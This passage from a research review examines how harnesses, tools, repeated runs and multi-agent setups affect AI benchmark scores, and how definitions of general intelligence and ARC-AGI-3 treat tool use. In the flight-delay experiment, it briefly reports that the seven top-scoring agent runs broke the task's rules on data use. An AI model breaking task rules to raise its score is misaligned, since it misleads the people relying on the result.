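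More recent leaderboards include enough combinations of models and harnesses to estimate their effects separately. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) treats the log-odds that an agent solves a task as the model's ability, plus the harness's effect, plus an adjustment for that particular pair, minus the task's difficulty. The table shows how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from each part. The "crossed" rows include only models that ran in several harnesses and harnesses that ran several models.

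| Results analysed | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38 percent is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models in that row appeared in only one harness. If a model and a harness always appear together, the data can't separate their effects. The crossed SWE-bench estimate is better but imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the harness's share of 2 to 39 percent.

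The clearest evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. An average agent with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have a 62 percent chance with a harness one standard deviation better, or an 82 percent chance with a model one standard deviation better.

These shares depend on which models are compared. If the Terminal-Bench models had differed only a third as much, the harness's share would have risen from 8 to 37 percent with no change in the harnesses themselves. So harnesses can explain little of the variation on a leaderboard with both weak and strong models, yet matter as much as the model to someone choosing between two of the latest ones. The results are also observational, since teams choose which model to put in which harness, and they may put more work into the harness when they have a strong model.

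The adjustment for model-harness pairs is small on average but can be large in particular cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the crossed runs, 53 percent, in a harness from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26 percent in that harness, compared with 38 to 39 percent in two others.

### How much identical runs differ

A model picks tokens partly at random, and one different choice early in a task can lead to a different outcome. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't fully prevent this. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, the same model ran twice at that setting, and 11.5 percent of tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

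Many of these changes cancel out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run. Detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs, and detecting one of 1 point takes about 36.

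GPT-6 Astra's score on a 50-task computer-use test had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five runs, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs faster, eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, but some of the others changed places.

Variation between identical runs matters more to someone who has only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six combinations of model and harness 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. In comparisons based on three runs each,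 the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules on using data, so anyone who picked the top score without checking how the agent got it would have picked a run that broke the rules.

### Several agents on one task

A harness can also run several copies of a model as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

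- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with each other.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent assigns the work, but the others can also talk among themselves.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total budget. The table gives average success rates in percent.

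| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting a wall in *Minecraft*, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of their budget on messages.

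Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. A strong agent leaves fewer errors for teammates to fix, but coordination still takes as much effort. The best team size also seemed to depend on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while discussion teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

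The 45 percent threshold is only weakly supported. It rests on a statistical link between the single agent's score and the effect of adding agents, which was no longer significant after correcting either for testing many terms at once or for having only six benchmarks. Some results also go against the threshold. Decentralised teams beat the single agent on office tasks (66.4 compared with 62.9 percent), even though the single agent scored well above the threshold, and centralised teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below it.

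The budgets were also tiny, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so messages between agents could easily use up tokens needed for the task. With much higher limits, the team of ten copies of Claude Opus 5 beat a single copy on BrowseComp, even though the single copy was far above the threshold.

That team may simply have used more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a single agent matched or beat five team designs when both could use the same number of thinking tokens, except when the single agent had trouble using a long input. *PACE* (2026) cites a test of 23 models in which debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers when both had the same budget.

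### Tokens, hours and extra attempts

A larger token budget can raise a score without changing the model or the harness design, but the gains often stop beyond a certain point. In METR's 2024 experiment, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. When METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

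Another way to use more compute is to run the agent several times and keep the best result. In the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts with a smaller model raised the typical AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model from the same family. The experiment used open-weight models on one task, and the improvements over the starting program were a third as large on flights from a later year.

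Extra attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds. In *AgentLens* (2026), the mid-range model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 coding test cases in all five runs, but 31 in at least one. GPT-6 Astra's failures on the computer-use test were far more consistent. It fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks in every run and six in none, so five attempts would raise the number completed from an average of 43.6 to only 44. The two tests differ, but the results suggest that a weaker model's failures may be more random, in which case repeated attempts could help it catch up.

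An agent that makes several attempts also needs a way to recognise the best one. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had an agent make independent attempts at machine-learning competitions and submit the one it judged best. On average, the submitted entry ranked 6.8 percentile points below the agent's best attempt.

### Whether newer models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary

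Developers often add features to a harness to make up for what models do badly. Early harnesses for machine-learning research used models that could only reply in text, so the harness had to run their code, return the errors and choose which draft to improve. If newer models can do all this themselves, elaborate harnesses should lose their advantage.

Brilliantov and colleagues found that letting a model read files and run code itself had by far the largest effect on its score. Adding search strategies, helper agents or parallel copies did not significantly improve it further. They also compared a simple harness, which ran one long session with a few tools, with four elaborate ones, using the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. With GLM 5.2, the simple harness earned a medal in 62.5 percent of competitions, and the best elaborate one in 47.1 percent. No elaborate harness significantly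 beat the simple one with any frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness was ahead on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers designed the simple harness themselves and may have tuned it better than the other harnesses, although they did fix bugs in those. The simple harness also kept resending its long history, so its model costs with GLM 5.2 were about six times those of one elaborate harness.

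METR likewise found no significant advantage for two commercial coding harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own harness. Both products mainly serve people who check in on the work, but METR's tests don't allow check-ins. On the Japanese finance exams, too, a developer's own harness was not always the best for its model.

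On coding leaderboards, the advantage of a more elaborate harness has shrunk over time. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SWE-bench Verified scores with those from a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. The more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain also fell by more than half in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the drop.

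Hu and colleagues also ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a fuller commercial-style harness. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents mostly repair a few functions, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, the advantage was largest for those of middling strength.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5 percent. A harness that no longer has an advantage on familiar tasks can therefore gain one on tasks that earlier models couldn't handle in any harness.

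Adding features to the harness didn't always raise the score. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max gained 5.9 points from helpers with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. It lost 4.9 points when old parts of the input were compressed, probably because this removed requirements that the model needed later.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested a prediction, made in advance, that stronger models depend less on their harness. It compared a simple loop with two harnesses that separate planning from action. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its harness about as much as the weakest. These figures leave out runs affected by a software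 fault. The simple loop also had different web tools and no text editor, which may explain part of the gap.

Developer-written procedures still help some recent models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that they improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results, even though the model had the information and tools to work out the procedures itself. It is unclear whether the content of the procedures helps or whether they help only by making the model do more computation.

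*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to match the results of other models working inside a harness. Models of the same size never fully caught up, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains that a harness running a search carries out many steps in sequence, which a model can't match if it reasons only briefly before answering. A model can therefore take over some of a harness's work by reasoning for longer, but it then needs tokens for work the harness previously organised.

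## Whether a model's tools count toward general intelligence

Two people can agree on every score so far and still disagree about whether a web browser brings AI any closer to general intelligence, because they mean different things by the term. The case that it does has four premises:

1. Images, tools, internet access and the ability to act raise a model's scores.
2. The improvement covers many kinds of task.
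3. It is an improvement in the whole system, not just in the tool.
4. The whole system is what "general intelligence" should describe.

Someone who rejects only the last premise can accept that tools let a model do far more and still say that the model is no more intelligent.

### Broad gains or many narrow ones

A score can rise without any gain in ability if an agent finds the answer key online or its harness contains advice written for the test. But the gains often remain under good controls. Bellam's placebo tools didn't help most models, and frontier models went from nearly always failing the deepest logic problems to nearly always solving them once they could run code. Some tools also lower scores, as the hand-written ones did for the weaker model in the study of building files, but the argument doesn't depend on every addition helping every model.

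It's harder to show that the gains are broad. A calculator helps with arithmetic and a tax database helps with tax. A developer could add a thousand such tools, and the system could still fail at a task that none of them covers. The AI researcher François Chollet argued similarly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

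The best reply is that the most useful tools are general-purpose. A code interpreter, a browser, and a mouse and keyboard all work for tasks that their designers never considered, and an agent with an interpreter can write a tool it lacks. In practice the gains are still uneven. When Epoch AI tested agents with these kinds of tools on its own staff's work, the agents did better at coding than at judging what mattered.

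### Crediting the model, the tool or the designer

When a model uses a calculator to work out the sales tax on a receipt, the calculator does the multiplication. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a tool can be closely coupled to someone's thinking without being part of it. On that view, the calculator helps the model with arithmetic without making the model itself any better at it.

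Some of the credit may also belong to whoever designed the tool. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an experiment with harnesses for a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one. On another game, it scored 0 percent both ways. The foundation concludes that scores with such harnesses partly reflect the human intelligence that went into building them, and that the gains don't carry over to unseen games. The example is less clear than that, because the harness builders were targeting three other games, and the harness transferred to one of these two new games but not the other.

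One way to tell whether a result comes from the model or its tools is to change one part of the system and keep the rest the same. On BrowseComp, web access barely helped GPT-4o but made a large difference to an agent trained to browse. A browser can't answer questions on its own, so it makes sense to attribute the result to the combination. The model's share is smaller when more of the solution is already in the tool, which can range from none, as with a blank notebook, to nearly all, as with a function that solves a whole puzzle.

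Models can also write their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards when it could run code. It wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. The model came up with the ideas in these programs, and the interpreter ran them.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

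Whether the term should describe the whole system depends partly on the definition, and three well-known ones treat tools and modalities quite differently.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems by performance and breadth. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach it on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rate the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging", the lowest general level, which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

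Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a multiplication done with a calculator counts as much as one done by the network itself. Images and sound matter only because some tasks need them. The paper leaves open whether the people in the comparison should have tools too. This can change the result, because an accountant is much harder to beat when using a spreadsheet than when working by hand.

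Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it gets. If two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. A language model with a chess engine attached would play chess very well but would be no better at learning games. A general tool such as an interpreter could count for more if it lets the system master new tasks with less experience.

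Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and give each a weight of 10 percent. Vision and hearing are two of the ten, so a text-only model can't score above 80 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Vision and hearing accounted for 10 points of the 30-point gain. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

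Scoring abilities separately makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers do hide such gaps, and call the results "capability contortions". For example, web search can hide a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and a very long input can hide its lack of lasting memory.

However, because this scale gives vision a fixed weight, an adult blind from birth would lose ten points without being any less intelligent. The ten abilities describe what a typical educated adult can do, but that doesn't mean general intelligence requires all of them. Whether a model can understand the world from text alone is a separate question.

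### A bookkeeper with no memory

Suppose an agent does a shop's books in twelve monthly sessions and starts each one with no memory of the last. One supplier prints a small "x" beside tax-exempt items. In January the agent taxes those items and the owner corrects it. Without a notebook, the agent repeats the mistake every month and needs twelve corrections a year, but if it can write down what the "x" means and read the note at the start of each session, it needs only one.

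The standard of Morris and colleagues counts only how well the agent keeps the books, which it does better with the notebook. By Chollet's standard, the whole system also learns more efficiently, since it needs one correction instead of twelve. But the notebook hides the fact that the network itself still stores nothing from one month to the next, and would still get zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

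The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They say that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking if it happened in their head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

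They think only some sources of information qualify. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote the address down because he had accepted it as true. The bookkeeping agent's notes could meet the same conditions if the harness loads them at the start of every session. A web search usually wouldn't, because strangers wrote the pages and the agent has never accepted their contents. So even on this view, a model that looks up everything online may lack knowledge of its own.

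One objection to Clark and Chalmers is that notebooks don't work much like human memory. The philosopher Robert Rupert pointed out that people remember some things better when they have made the connections themselves, and that a notebook like Otto's has no such effect. The differences matter in practice for the bookkeeping agent, which has to recognise that the "x" is worth recording and may have to find that note among 5,000 others a year later.

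Some of what a bookkeeper learns is also hard to write down. After a few months, a person can read the supplier's scrawled 4s and 9s at a glance. The agent can write "his 4s look like 9s" as a reminder to be careful, but the note doesn't make it much better at telling them apart.

The shop's owner should mostly care how the agent performs with its notebook, because it will always have one. Someone who wants to predict how it will do in a different job needs to know which missing abilities the notebook makes up for. A fair test would run the agent with and without notes, and include things that are hard to record in notes, such as handwriting. If the agent keeps up with a person on the supplier's rules but falls behind on the handwriting, the notebook has been making up for an ability the agent lacks.

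### Krakauer on the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also argues for judging a model and its tools together. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing literate people without letting them write. His evidence relies on an older idea of general intelligence, based on psychologists' observation more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores.

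Krakauer treated models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If the models' scores on every benchmark rose and fell in exact proportion, this single combination would explain 100 percent of the variation. The table uses four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of maths problems and a coding test.

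| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor peaked when every developer relied on larger models and more data, which raised all abilities together. In his account, developers then specialised, and tools such as code interpreters and web search began to handle procedural work. As evidence, he cites a change in how the factor weights five benchmarks. Its direction turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek-V3 was added to the data, far more than at most other steps.

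The connection with tools is only an interpretation. His data don't record which models had tools, and he notes that the benchmarks were designed to test models without them. A code interpreter could hardly have done the coding for models tested without one. The change in direction also depends heavily on a single unusual model. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3 rotates the factor by 5.6 degrees, and leaving out GPT-4 rotates it by 3.4 degrees.

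The figure of 64 percent is weak evidence that the factor declined. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few to run his significance test on four benchmarks. A rough calculation suggests that with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would by chance give a leading factor of about 60 percent on average. The best models were also close to the maximum score on several of these tests by then, and correlations tend to weaken when scores barely differ.

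The earlier decline has somewhat better support. On five benchmarks, the factor explained 92 percent of the variation in the second period and 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. But a weaker factor would mean only that the models ahead on one benchmark were less reliably ahead on the others, not that AI had become less general. If every model could do everything perfectly, for example, there would be no variation for a factor to explain.

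### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, tests something close to his definition of intelligence. In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels build on what the agent had to learn in earlier ones. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten people, seeing it for the first time, completed every level.

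If a typical person who finishes a level needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Reasoning, tool calls and notes don't count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game an agent needs and ignores how much computation it uses.

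At launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it held that a general intelligence shouldn't need help designed for the task. It acknowledged that a model might still use its own tools behind the developer's interface, where outsiders can't see them.

Much of the trouble was memory. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and, as the game went on, its oldest moves as well. The model therefore had to choose each move without its earlier plans. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising the history when it grew too long, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

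ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on a set of 55 unpublished games. In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, called the "provider adapter", preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's policy is to leave code execution and web search off unless it states otherwise, and it doesn't report turning on either one in these two harnesses.

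| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A footnote to OpenAI's announcement explains that the 99.9 percent it reports was achieved with the adapter. OpenAI lists that score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which was achieved with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison, using the standard harness for both, is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

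The result is therefore evidence about memory, not about calculators or search engines. The foundation's complaint about hand-built strategies doesn't apply to the adapter's settings, because they aren't specific to these games. Noqta quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer. ARC Prize still reports both scores, because the standard harness treats every developer's model alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

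With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games. But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

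In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity in action efficiency and made "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason was that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Before any model had solved the benchmark, Lukas Donkers, who helped design the games, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived.

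Weaker models have also scored higher when run as agents that can write code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 percent on the public games with this method. The team reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which helped somewhat. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), agents running an open model saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. They scored 75.56 percent on a competition leaderboard without training on the test games.

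ARC Prize treats a score that Astra earned with a code sandbox as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no interpreter or even a scratch pad. Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's argument might reply that the combination is what should be tested. A fair comparison would then require giving the people an interpreter too, which would help the programmers among them far more than the rest.

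The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter but 70.3 percent in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2, presumably also with an adapter. So Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is better at relying on the notes it writes, while OpenAI's Astra is slightly better when it can keep its reasoning. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.
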